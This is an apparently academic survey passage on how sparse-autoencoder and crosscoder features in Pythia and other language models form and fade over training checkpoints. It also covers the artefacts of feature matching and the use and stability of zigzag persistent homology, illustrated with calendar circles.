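In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders with up to 98,304 units to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, and plotted each unit's decoder norm over training. Some units existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Units that respond to the preceding word piece appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while units that help the model continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The units' directions also changed so much around step 1,000 that their directions before and after were nearly at right angles.

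To check whether the decoder norm measures anything real, they also trained simple linear classifiers at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a given unit fires. Classifier error and decoder norm had a mean correlation of −0.87, so the classifiers were usually more accurate for units with larger norms.

Most units that emerged during training kept a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints fall before step 10,000, so a lifetime measured this way depends partly on which checkpoints the researcher saved. Of two units that last to the end, one that appears at step 1,000 is present at 21 checkpoints (66%), while one that appears at step 14,000 is present at only 12 (38%), although it exists for 90% of training.

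### Keeping one numbering throughout training

The memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a less demanding method called SAE-Track. It trains an SAE with an L1 penalty at the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE as a copy of the previous trained one, so each unit keeps its number. Later SAEs need at most a twentieth of the first one's training data.

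For each unit, Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that activate it most at the final checkpoint. They then measured how similar the model's activations on those inputs were at every earlier checkpoint, compared with random inputs. For most units, the similarity rose gradually. Units for single word pieces scored high from the start, while units for broader concepts scored low at first and rose later. Because the inputs come from the final checkpoint, this measure can show a learned feature forming but not one that formed and then vanished.

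Copying the weights could also create continuity that the network lacks. As a check, the team ran the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar curves, so the gradual formation does not depend on the direction of copying. Unit 512 may still not mean the same thing throughout training. Some units shifted from one word to another, and the team warns that strict tracking from the first checkpoint to the last is unrealistic.

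He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, keep one numbering by fitting a single dictionary to weights instead of activations. Their subject is the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for every possible next word piece. It has one row per word piece, so the rows have permanent labels, much as inputs in a probe set do. For word piece v, the method combines the rows x_v,t from all checkpoints t into one code z_v. Unit i is active for that word piece at checkpoint t only if

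z_v,i · ‖d_i,t‖ > θ_i,

where θ_i is a learned threshold. Without the decoder norm in this rule, a unit would be active for a word piece at every checkpoint or at none. With it, a unit can switch on or off during training and keep its number. The loss adds the mean squared error of the reconstructed rows to a penalty on how often each unit is active. That penalty levels off for large contributions, so it does not keep pushing strong units towards zero as an L1 penalty does.

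He and colleagues fitted such dictionaries to 32 checkpoints each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. They combined six measures of change, including changes in norm and direction, and looked for the period when these changes coincided. In all three Pythia models, this was between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of training. The result was statistically significant compared with versions of the data in which they shifted each measure independently in time (p = 0.005 for two models and 0.04 for the third). In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came at 1% to 3% of training and was not significant (p = 0.12).

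The results on whether individual units lasted were much less robust than the results on timing. In the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of units peaked early and decayed. When the team left the checkpoints before step 256 out of the dictionary, the share was 0.02%.

A birth in the readout also isn't necessarily when a network learns something. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear classifier on the last activation vector separated singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

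### When a birth or a death is an artefact

Crosscoders and separate SAEs give very different results for the same model. In Pythia-160M, most crosscoder units that emerge during training persist, but when features were matched across separate SAEs, more than half of even the most broadly active ones seemed to disappear. The studies differ in layers and definitions, but much of the gap could come from the choice of tool.

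SAE training starts from random weights, so different seeds produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on identical activations from Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same unit in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of units were shared, and only 30% with a larger dictionary on the larger model Llama 3 8B. If this rule were used to match SAEs trained with different seeds at neighbouring checkpoints, it would record more than half the units as dying even if the network had not changed.

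Such errors compound along a chain. Stecher and colleagues followed features across five transitions between step 1,000 and step 143,000. If the matching missed 16% of the surviving features at each transition, 42% would appear to reach the end even if the network had lost none. That is close to the 43% reported for the most broadly active quarter in Pythia-160M. A miss rate of 64% would leave 0.6%, the share reported for the least active quarter. This calculation assumes that misses are independent. Matching on firing may well miss fewer units than matching on directions, but Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries agree more when SAEs are trained for longer. They trained on 8 billion word pieces, while Stecher and colleagues used 4,000 steps of 64 activations each. Even the contrast between broad and narrow features could be partly an artefact, since rarely active units tend to be the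 least reproducible.

A simple control would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match their features, because any feature death between them would be false. Stecher and colleagues did repeat their analysis with other seeds, and the number of persistent features changed by no more than 12%. This suggests that the count is stable, but different features could have persisted each time.

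Units that depend on the seed can still reflect structure that SAEs share. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a unit reappeared in another SAE with a mean probability of about 0.75. Units that almost never reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, even after a correction for how rarely they fired. But together these units spanned much the same region of activation space in every SAE, although different seeds led to different directions within it. When a feature seems to die between checkpoints, the new SAE may therefore be describing the same region with other units.

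Matching by a correlation threshold can split one learned feature in two or join unrelated units into one. If the correlation between a unit and its successor slips from 0.51 to 0.49, a death and a birth are recorded, although the correlation has barely changed. For the opposite error, suppose a unit fires at 200 of the 20,000 positions, its successor at those 200 and 200 others, and the next unit only at those 200 others, all with equal strength. Each neighbouring pair has a correlation of about 0.70, well above the threshold, so all three can count as one learned feature even though the first and last never fire at the same position.

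Crosscoders have no matching threshold, but they can still split one concept among units that exist at different times. Ge and colleagues found several units for long repeated passages, each of which existed for only part of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one of them was active at any checkpoint. The smallest dictionary used three units for this concept and the largest used eight, so the larger dictionary produced more births and deaths from the same network. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and mostly limited to units that fire often.

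An L1 penalty can also make a shared feature look as if only one model had it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, a 2025 paper on models before and after chat training, describes two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a unit's decoder norm to zero in a model that still represents the concept. In latent decoupling, the two models' versions of the concept end up in different units. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) avoids L1 for this reason and keeps a fixed number of the largest activations per batch. The crosscoders of Bayazit and colleagues do use an L1 penalty. Measuring effects instead of norms does not remove the problem, because a unit with a decoder norm of zero has no effect. Shrinkage could in principle explain why the "man" feature seems to vanish at the middle checkpoint.

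Very large activations also distort TopK dictionaries. In many language models, a few enormous values make the activations vary mostly along a single direction, which accounts for 93% of the variance in Pythia-160M. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that TopK SAEs often build this direction out of dozens of partly aligned units whose other components cancel. Many combinations work equally well, so each seed finds a different one. Removing one unit breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the unit looks important. Among the 50 units ranked most important in Pythia-160M, only 9% reappeared under another seed.

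These units make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they affect estimates of importance more than counts of deaths. That makes the measured effects of ablating persistent features in Pythia-160M harder to trust, since they come from TopK SAEs on the same model. The distortion may also change during training. In layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the largest activation was 292 at step 10,000, 624 at step 40,000 and 290 at the end. Delisle and Tan recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 units that reappear to between 73% and 99.5%. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so ordinary seed dependence remains.

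Sometimes the network does change, but the number of units that die describes the change poorly. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active units in the last layer of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39. The activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and giving the SAE ten times as much training at the final checkpoint barely changed the number of active units. The model's prediction loss kept improving throughout, so the loss of 573 active units does not show that the network lost 573 pieces of knowledge.

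### How the features are arranged

Even a perfect tracker would list only which features were learned, when each was present and how strong it was, not how the features lie relative to one another. For example, seven units for the days of the week could keep their firing patterns and norms while the circle they form flattened into a line. Matching features by direction could also record many of them as lost if every direction in a layer rotated together, even though the distances between activations, and any complex built from those distances, would stay the same.

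A few measures do describe relations between features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, treat forgetting as the rotation and shrinking of feature directions and use a quantity called allocated capacity. For a feature with vector φᵢ it is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)².

It equals 1 when φᵢ is at right angles to every other feature vector, however short φᵢ is, and falls when other features overlap with φᵢ. A feature therefore doesn't necessarily become harder to read when its decoder norm falls. Ge and colleagues sum a closely related quantity over all units and find that the total falls and then rises around step 1,000. Stecher and colleagues instead link two features when the firing pattern of one lies inside that of the other. By the end of training, these links connect 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M to the persistent ones.

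Capacities and their totals don't capture the overall shape of the features. Six feature vectors of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.4 to exactly two others and at right angles to the rest, could form either a single ring of six or two separate triangles. Every feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.4²), or about 0.76, in both cases, so the totals also match. If we join the features that overlap and fill the triangles, the ring has one component and one loop, while the triangles have two components and no loop. A training run could turn one arrangement into the other without changing any feature's norm or capacity.

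## How can checkpoints be turned into complexes, and what would a bar mean?

What a bar over training means depends on what the points of the complex represent. If they represent features, homology can distinguish a ring of six overlapping features from two triangles. The points could also represent probe inputs or tasks. The table compares four constructions.

| Construction | Points | Edges join | A component is | An unfilled loop is |
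|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation complex | Probe inputs | Inputs with nearby activations | A group of inputs whose activations lie apart from the rest | Inputs in a cyclic arrangement |
| Direction complex | Directions of learned features | Directions with high cosine similarity | A family of similar directions | Directions that run round a circle |
| Co-firing complex | Learned features, matched across checkpoints | Features that fire together | Features with linked contexts | Overlapping contexts that close into a ring |
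| Capability complex | Tasks the model passes | Tasks it also passes in combination | Tasks linked by working combinations | Combinations that work in pairs but not all together |

In each case, a bar covers the checkpoints over which a component or loop continues.

### Inputs as points

An activation complex is built only from the distances between activation vectors within one layer of one checkpoint. Two checkpoints' spaces don't need to be aligned first, because rotating a whole space leaves its distances unchanged and the shared input labels already match the points. Gardinazzi and colleagues relied on the same property when they compared layers.

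The drawback is that a bar describes inputs, so if a loop runs through inputs 3, 17, 40 and 52, a researcher still has to work out what the network represents about them. A learned feature that is absent from every probe input cannot affect the barcode.

### Learned features as points

A direction complex seems closer to the original question, since its points are the decoder directions of an SAE. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, built a simple version for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of directions, dropped the pairs below a threshold T, and took the connected components. Each component was a candidate for a feature that needs several dimensions. For each candidate, they switched off all the other SAE units, reconstructed the activations and plotted them.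 Some of these plots showed days and months arranged in circles. The points on those circles are inputs, and the directions served only to pick out the relevant part of activation space.

Whether the directions themselves form a loop depends on the size of the dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that larger SAEs covered it with more units, each active on a shorter arc. Suppose the directions are evenly spaced and T = 0.6. With 4 units, neighbours have a cosine of 0, so the complex has four components and no loop. With 8 units, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 and form a ring, and 24 units also give one loop. Someone who switched to a larger dictionary partway through training could therefore record the birth of a loop even though the circle had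 not changed. This may not happen with every circle. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs of Michaud and colleagues soon stopped benefiting from extra units. The calendar circles vary in this way, and Engels and colleagues describe their overall shape as a cone.

A co-firing complex joins features that fire together, whether or not their directions are similar. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that units that often fire together can have dissimilar directions. Its graph of GPT-2 features uses correlations over a corpus, while the accompanying notebook uses decoder vectors and produces a somewhat different graph.

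Stecher and colleagues come closest to a co-firing complex over training, with their links between features whose firing patterns are nested. If T_u and T_v are the sets of positions at which features u and v fire, they draw a link from the broader feature u to the narrower feature v only when

|T_u ∩ T_v| / |T_v| ≥ τ

and the link survives in at least 80% of 30 resamplings of the text. Anyone who wanted to compute homology from these links would have to change two things. The team recalibrates τ at every checkpoint to limit the expected number of chance links, so a link can appear or vanish merely because τ moved. They also remove any link that a chain of other links already implies. Suppose u contains v and w, and both v and w contain x. The direct link from u to x would split the square u–v–x–w into two filled triangles. Removing it leaves an unfilled loop that exists only because someone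 tidied the graph.

A more serious problem for both feature-based complexes is that their points can appear and disappear between checkpoints. If the network does not change between two checkpoints, but the matching misses one feature in the ring of six and gives it a new label, the old and new rings are separate loops in the union, as in the earlier example where input e replaced d. One bar therefore ends and another begins. If the matching misses each feature independently with a probability of 10%, the ring keeps its bar across one transition with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and across five transitions with a probability of about 0.04. Missing one feature affects components less, because the five matched features stay connected.

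Complexes with different points can also be linked by maps instead of shared labels. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) does this for successive layers, where each layer is a function that maps the previous layer's activations to its own. Training provides no such function between the dictionaries of two checkpoints, so a researcher would still need a matching to define the map, and the map would be undefined for any feature without a match.

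### Tasks as points

The October 2026 proposal by Liu and colleagues builds complexes from what the model can do instead of from its activations. The researcher first draws up a fixed complex K* of everything to be tested. Each point is a single task, such as adding two integers. Each edge is a relation or transfer between two tasks, and each face is a joint behaviour that does not reduce to its parts. A face may fill a loop of any number of edges, not just a triangle.

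Every piece σ has its own scored test, with several paraphrases of the prompt and several random seeds. Its score s_t(σ) at checkpoint t is the median over all combinations of paraphrase and seed, and lies between 0 and 1. For a reliability threshold θ, the capability complex is

K_t(θ) = {σ : s_t(τ) ≥ θ for σ itself and for every piece τ on its boundary}.

If a model passes a joint test but fails one of the single tasks, the joint test does not count as passed. This ensures that K_t(θ) is a complex.

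The complex can change with the threshold θ or with the checkpoint. At a fixed checkpoint, lowering θ can only add pieces, so ordinary persistence applies. For example, suppose three tasks each score 0.9, their pairs score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the joint test of all three scores 0.3. A loop appears when θ falls to 0.6 and fills when θ falls to 0.3. At a fixed θ, training can both add and remove pieces, so following the checkpoints requires a zigzag. Liu and colleagues recommend varying θ as well, because a fixed threshold can make a smooth improvement look sudden.

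They work through one example by hand, with θ fixed and four stages of training:

| Stage | What changes | Edges present | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₀ | – | ab, bc | 0 |
| L₁ | The model gains ca | ab, bc, ca | 1 |
| L₂ | The model loses ca | ab, bc | 0 |
| L₃ | The model gains task d, with cd and da | ab, bc, cd, da | 1 |

Each stage either contains the next or lies inside it, so the example needs no bridges. The module for loops is 0 → F ← 0 → F, where F is a one-dimensional vector space, which gives one bar at L₁ and another at L₃. Liu and colleagues add that calling the later loop a recovery would require independent evidence from the model's behaviour.

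Bars in a capability complex are easy to misread. A loop means the model can do the tasks in pairs but not yet all together, so the end of its bar may be a sign of improvement. Much learning doesn't show up in the bars, because a new task that connects to one old task by a single edge changes neither the number of components nor the number of loops. If the test plan K* omits a face, the loop around it stays open however good the model becomes. But testing 20 tasks with all their pairs and triples takes 1,350 tests at each checkpoint. If the model passes all of them and then one single-task score slips below θ, the complex loses 191 pieces at once.

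Liu and colleagues are strict about what would count as a discovery. They distinguish three levels:

- **Candidate cell event.** The set of pieces that the model has mastered changes, under a rule fixed in advance.
- **Candidate topological emergence.** The change also alters the homology, meaning that the map it induces between the homology groups is not an isomorphism.
- **Candidate capability emergence.** The change in homology also passes a test of robustness and a comparison with a null model, both specified before the analysis, and the model improves on an independent, held-out transfer task.

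The proposal leaves the choice of statistical test to each study, which would have to register its own measure of how much two barcodes differ, grid of thresholds, null model, rejection bound and correction for multiple testing. The proposal reports no data from any model, so nobody yet knows how often a change would pass. Liu and colleagues treat the capability complex and the activation complex as ways to answer different questions, and leave it to experiments to determine whether the two complexes' barcodes agree.

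### Cut or filled in

The loop in L₁ can disappear in two ways, and both lower the count from 1 to 0. Losing the edge ca cuts the loop, which means that the model has forgotten a combination of two tasks. Gaining a face across a, b and c fills the loop, which means that the model has learned to combine all three.

Liu and colleagues therefore advise storing the type of every piece that changes. The half-steps of the zigzag also contain this information. With a union bridge, the bar of a filled loop ends at checkpoint t because the union already contains the new face. The bar of a cut loop ends at t+½ because the union still contains the old edges. Intersection bridges reverse these endpoints. A researcher who reports only checkpoint positions should therefore keep a record of the half-steps, because the two kinds of ending look identical without them.

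In an activation complex, a change of scale alone can cut or fill a loop, even when the inputs keep the same arrangement. For example, if the twelve months are equally spaced on a circle of radius R, and points no more than 0.8 apart are joined, the complex has a loop while R is between about 0.46 and 1.55. If the circle grows beyond that range, neighbouring months lose their edges and the loop is cut. If it shrinks below that range, edges join months a third of the way round from each other and the loop is filled. The nearest-neighbour rule avoids this particular error because it ignores scale.

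### Days and months: the favourable case

The calendar circles are probably the best candidates for loops in an activation cloud that correspond to learned features. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of it with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

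There is also a good account of where the circles come from. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them. For simple word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from such co-occurrences, they prove that the vector for a month at position x in the year is then proportional to

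[a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …],

where x runs from −1 to 1. When co-occurrence decays exponentially with the time between months, the coefficients aₙ shrink as n grows. The first pair of coordinates therefore dominates, and it traces a circle. Large language models show much the same geometry.

The same theory applies to historical years, but years do not wrap around, so they lie on an open curve. A network could learn the order of the months and the order of the years equally well, yet homology would detect a loop only in the months. Engels and colleagues did see the years of the twentieth century arranged in a circle in GPT-2, but in a two-dimensional plot, where an open curve can look closed. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the circle of fifths from the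 statistics of musical chords.

On this account, a loop is weaker evidence of what a network can do. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that month circles arise as a by-product of compression in a two-layer model trained only to list the words it has seen so far. GPT-2 also has circles for days and months, yet Engels and colleagues found that it correctly answered only 8 of 49 calendar questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. In a model like this, a loop's bar could begin long before the model gains the skill one might attribute to the loop.

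A model can do arithmetic on months without using the circle to do it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and later converts 14 into February. When they copied the internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The addition happens around layer 18, but a circle for the answer does not reliably appear at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25. This is compatible with the earlier interventions if the circle encodes which month the question names and plays no part in the sum. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues instead found circles with periods such as 5 and 10, so a loop there could come from decimal arithmetic even if every probe input were about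 months.

It is also doubtful that the weekday circle is continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven separate clusters in calendar order, with little of significance between them. Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for explicit clock times it was at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02. Homology cannot settle this dispute, because seven well-spaced clusters and a continuous circle both produce one loop.

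Whether the loop shows up depends on the probe set. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have a loop over a wide range of distances, from 0.87 to 1.95. But Gupta and colleagues found that in excerpts from ordinary web pages, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 radii around their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Clusters that wide overlap, and stray points could easily fill the hole. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. When they put each day into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii.

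Someone looking for this loop should therefore build the probe set from sentences that differ only in the day, and subtract each sentence's average before measuring distances. The subtraction uses one checkpoint at a time, so it does not reintroduce the alignment problem, but it requires knowing in advance which loop to look for. The scatter figures also measure variation only within the plane of the weekday circle, while distances in the full activation space include variation in every other direction.

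### A straight direction: the unfavourable case

Circles like these may be uncommon. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 units and could not explain why they had not found more multi-dimensional features they could interpret.

Suppose instead that a network learns a single straight direction, independent of everything else it represents. If the activations spread evenly along it, the underlying shape X becomes X × [0, s], where s is the length of the spread. An interval has no holes, so the thicker shape has the same holes as X. If the direction has only two values, on and off, a large enough gap between them turns X into two separate copies of itself, which doubles the number of holes.

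A finite cloud of points can behave more strangely than either ideal shape. For example, the twelve months might lie on a circle of radius 1, with two probe sentences for each month, one in the present tense and one in the past. At first the network does not distinguish tense, so both sentences for a month have the same activation. It then learns a direction for tense, perpendicular to the circle's plane, which separates each pair by a distance s. The complex joins points that are at most 0.8 apart.

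| Separation s | Components | Loops | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The two tenses coincide |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The tenses have separated, but every edge survives |
| 0.7 | 1 | 13 | Edges between neighbouring months in different tenses have gone, leaving twelve unfilled squares |
| 1.5 | 2 | 2 | Each tense has its own ring |

The network has learned one feature, which is straight, but the number of loops has gone from 1 to 13 to 2. At s = 0.5, a simple classifier could separate the tenses perfectly, though the barcode showed no sign of the separation. At s = 1.5, the second loop is a copy of the month circle and doesn't represent tense. Real clouds are less regular, so the numbers would rarely be this extreme.

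Components are the more natural place to look for a direction with two values. Paluzo-Hidalgo proves that if a flat boundary separates two classes of points, one can surround the points with balls so that the resulting complex never connects the two classes. The proof makes each ball small enough to stay on its own side of the boundary. Balls that small may not connect all the members of a class, so the complex may have more than two components. If one fixed distance is used for the whole cloud, the two classes appear as exactly two components only when the gap between them is wider than that distance and a chain of shorter steps connects the members of each class.

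The twelve squares also show why a long bar means less in a zigzag over checkpoints than in ordinary persistence. At s = 0.7, ordinary persistence would give each square a bar from 0.70 to 0.87, which looks like noise next to a month loop's bar from 0.52 to 1.73. In a zigzag with the distance fixed at 0.8, the squares last as long as s stays between about 0.61 and 0.8, which could be most of training. Even if s grows smoothly, all twelve appear at once when it passes 0.61.

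## When does a small change in the data leave the barcode nearly unchanged?

In the example with months and tenses, a separation of 0.609 gives one loop and a separation of 0.611 gives thirteen. A difference that small could come from rounding or from slightly rewording the probe inputs, so a zigzag barcode is only useful as a diagnostic if most changes of that size leave it nearly unchanged. A stability theorem guarantees that small changes in the data change the barcode only slightly. Ordinary persistence has a strong stability theorem, but the one for zigzag persistence does not cover small shifts in the activations at a fixed distance.

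### Measuring the change

The bottleneck distance compares two barcodes by pairing their bars. The mismatch between a bar from b to d and a bar from b′ to d′ is max(|b − b′|, |d − d′|), the larger of the two endpoint shifts. A bar may also stay unpaired, with a mismatch of half its length, because moving both ends to the middle shrinks it to nothing. The mismatch of a pairing is the largest mismatch among its pairs and unpaired bars, and the bottleneck distance is the smallest mismatch that any pairing achieves. One badly matched long bar can therefore set the distance by itself, and short unpaired bars add little, however many there are.

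The interleaving distance compares the vector spaces and maps from which the barcodes come. Let M_r be the homology of one cloud's complex at distance r, and N_r that of another's. An ε-interleaving consists of linear maps

f_r : M_r → N_{r+ε} and g_r : N_r → M_{r+ε}

for every r. They must be compatible with the maps that already exist as r grows, and satisfy

g_{r+ε} ∘ f_r = (M_r → M_{r+2ε}) and f_{r+ε} ∘ g_r = (N_r → N_{r+2ε}).

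So we can map a hole in the first cloud at distance r to the second cloud at r + ε, then back to the first at r + 2ε. This gives the same result as staying in the first cloud while r grows by 2ε. The interleaving distance is the smallest ε that allows this (strictly, the infimum).

For ordinary persistence, the two distances are equal. Botnan and Lesnick (2016), in *Algebraic Stability of Zigzag Persistence Modules*, call the harder half of this result, that the bars move no further than the modules, perhaps the central theorem of persistent homology. The original version concerns two functions γ and κ on the same space. If the space grows by admitting points in order of their values, the two barcodes satisfy

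d_B ≤ max |γ − κ|,

so they differ by no more than the functions do.

The same reasoning works for activation clouds. If no distance between two inputs changes by more than ε, every edge in the first cloud's complex at r is also in the second's at r + ε, and every edge in the second's at r + ε is in the first's at r + 2ε. These inclusions give an ε-interleaving, so the bars move by at most ε. If each of the ten points on the circle moves by at most 0.01, distances change by at most 0.02. The loop's bar from 0.618 to 1.902 then matches a bar whose ends lie within 0.02 of its own, and any additional bar is at most 0.04 long.

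This guarantee applies to each checkpoint separately, but it depends on letting r vary. A zigzag over training fixes r and varies the checkpoint instead.

### What the zigzag theorems compare

An interleaving requires maps from each position to later ones, and a zigzag lacks these because its arrows alternate in direction. Botnan and Lesnick solve this by replacing single positions with windows. For each window from x to y, they combine the vector spaces at all positions inside it and treat elements as equal if the zigzag's maps connect them. Each window then has a map into any wider window that contains it, so all the arrows point the same way. A shift by ε widens the window by ε at both ends.

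Each bar of the zigzag becomes a region in the plane of windows, which they call a block. With intersection bridges, an end of a bar is closed if the last position there is a checkpoint and open if it is a bridge. A loop that loses an edge has a closed end, and a loop that fills has an open one. The version of the bottleneck distance for blocks pairs bars only if their ends are of the same kinds, and it changes the cost of leaving a bar unpaired:

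| Ends of the bar | Cost of leaving it unpaired |
|---|---|
| One closed, one open | Half its length |
| Both open | A quarter of its length |
| Both closed | Not allowed |

With these definitions, Botnan and Lesnick proved that

d_I ≤ d_B ≤ (5/2) · d_I.

The factor 5/2 came only from bars with two open ends, whose blocks are triangles. Bjerkevik (2016), in *Stability of higher-dimensional interval decomposable persistence modules*, proved that the bottleneck distance d_B equals the interleaving distance d_I for triangles, and therefore for all zigzags. Bjerkevik also found two-parameter modules made of rectangles whose barcodes are three times as far apart as the modules themselves, so equality can fail for other two-parameter modules. Anyone who compares bars without regard to whether their ends are open or closed may have to double the bound.

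These theorems bound the change in the barcode by the change in the zigzag's vector spaces and maps, and they cover shifts in timing. Suppose two training runs pass through the same complexes in the same order, but each change comes up to one checkpoint earlier or later in the second run. Treating the whole history of complexes as one space with time as a function on it shows that the bars move by at most one checkpoint. Carlsson, de Silva and Morozov proved this case in 2009, and Botnan and Lesnick give a second proof. However, neither result bounds how much the vector spaces change when the activations move slightly.

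### One edge breaks a bar

Suppose a loop lasts from checkpoint 0 to checkpoint 10, and the cutoff for joining inputs is 0.80. The loop's edge between inputs 3 and 17 has length 0.79 throughout. A second run is identical except that this edge has length 0.81 at checkpoint 5. The loop then cannot close at checkpoint 5, so its single bar splits into two, from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10.

| Pairing | Highest cost |
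|---|---|
| Long bar with the bar from 0 to 4 | 6 |
| Long bar with the bar from 6 to 10 | 6 |
| No bars paired | 5 |

The bottleneck distance is 5, half the length of the original bar. The distance between the original barcode and an empty one is also 5, so by this measure, losing the loop at one checkpoint out of eleven changes the barcode as much as if the loop had never formed. A break nearer either end of the bar gives a smaller distance. If the edge were too long at checkpoint 2 instead, the bars would run from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 10, and the distance would be 3.

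The jump does not depend on how far the edge exceeds the cutoff. Lengths of 0.79999 and 0.80001 would give the same two barcodes, and for a loop lasting 100 checkpoints, the barcode could move by 50. No constant times the shift in the activations can bound the change in the barcode.

This is consistent with the zigzag theorems, because the modules are also far apart. With intersection bridges, all three bars have two closed ends. Such bars cannot stay unpaired, and one bar cannot pair with two, so the block distance and the interleaving distance are both infinite.

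If every distance at every checkpoint differs from the 0.80 cutoff by more than ε, changing them all by up to ε leaves every complex, and therefore the barcode, unchanged. That condition is hard to meet. With 500 inputs and 100 checkpoints there are about 12.5 million distances, and if their values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 12,500 of them lie within 0.001 of the cutoff. Most of these edges won't affect a long bar, because a loop can often reroute through filled triangles. But if there is only one way round the hole, losing a single edge can break the bar.

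The nearest-neighbour rule also has a cutoff, between each input's tenth and eleventh neighbours. If these are almost equally far away, a tiny shift can swap them. To rule this out when every distance may change by up to ε, the gap between the two distances must exceed 2ε for every input at every checkpoint.

Ferrari and colleagues stated in 2026 that no general theorem shows that small changes in the data generating a zigzag leave its barcode nearly unchanged. A claim that small changes in a network's weights barely affect the barcode would also need a bound on how far those changes can move the activations. Applied papers sometimes cite Carlsson and de Silva's 2010 paper for this claim, but that paper is the wrong source, since Botnan and Lesnick still described a stability theorem for zigzag modules as a well-known problem in 2016. Botnan and Lesnick's own theorem does not support the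 claim either.

### Components are safer than loops

The results closest to what a training run would need come from research on flocks and swarms. In *Stable Signatures for Dynamic Graphs and Dynamic Metric Spaces via Zigzag Persistence*, Kim and Mémoli (2018) study a finite set of points whose pairwise distances vary continuously with time. They compute the set's zigzag barcode at a fixed cutoff, as one would for checkpoints, but in continuous time.

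For two systems X and Y with the same labelled points, Kim and Mémoli's distance is at most ε if, for every pair of points and every time t,

min { d_X(s) : |s − t| ≤ ε } ≤ d_Y(t),

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. In other words, whenever two points are close in one system, they must have been at least as close in the other within ε of that time. (The full definition also compares systems with different points.) This measure tolerates delays. If the distance between two points follows 1 + cos t in one system and runs π/4 ahead in the other, the systems are π/4 apart. It does not tolerate errors in distance, since two systems that never change are either identical or infinitely far apart.

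Kim and Mémoli prove that the barcodes for components differ by at most twice this distance. They give counterexamples for loops, voids and holes of every higher dimension. The counterexample for loops compares two systems of four points, using a cutoff equal to the side length of a square. In the first system, the points stay fixed at the corners of the square. In the second, one point repeatedly moves away from the centre and returns to its corner every π units of time. The two systems are at most π/2 apart, because the moving point is back at its corner within π/2 of any moment. The first system has a loop for all time, but the second has one only at the isolated instants when the moving point is at its corner, so the bottleneck distance between their barcodes is infinite.

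Components behave better than loops because the components of a whole window can be worked out from the components at each moment. Two inputs are connected in the window if they are linked by a chain of inputs in which each neighbouring pair shares a component at some moment. The loops of a window can't be worked out from the loops at each moment. In the earlier four-input example, where two pairs swapped partners, neither checkpoint had a loop, but their union did.

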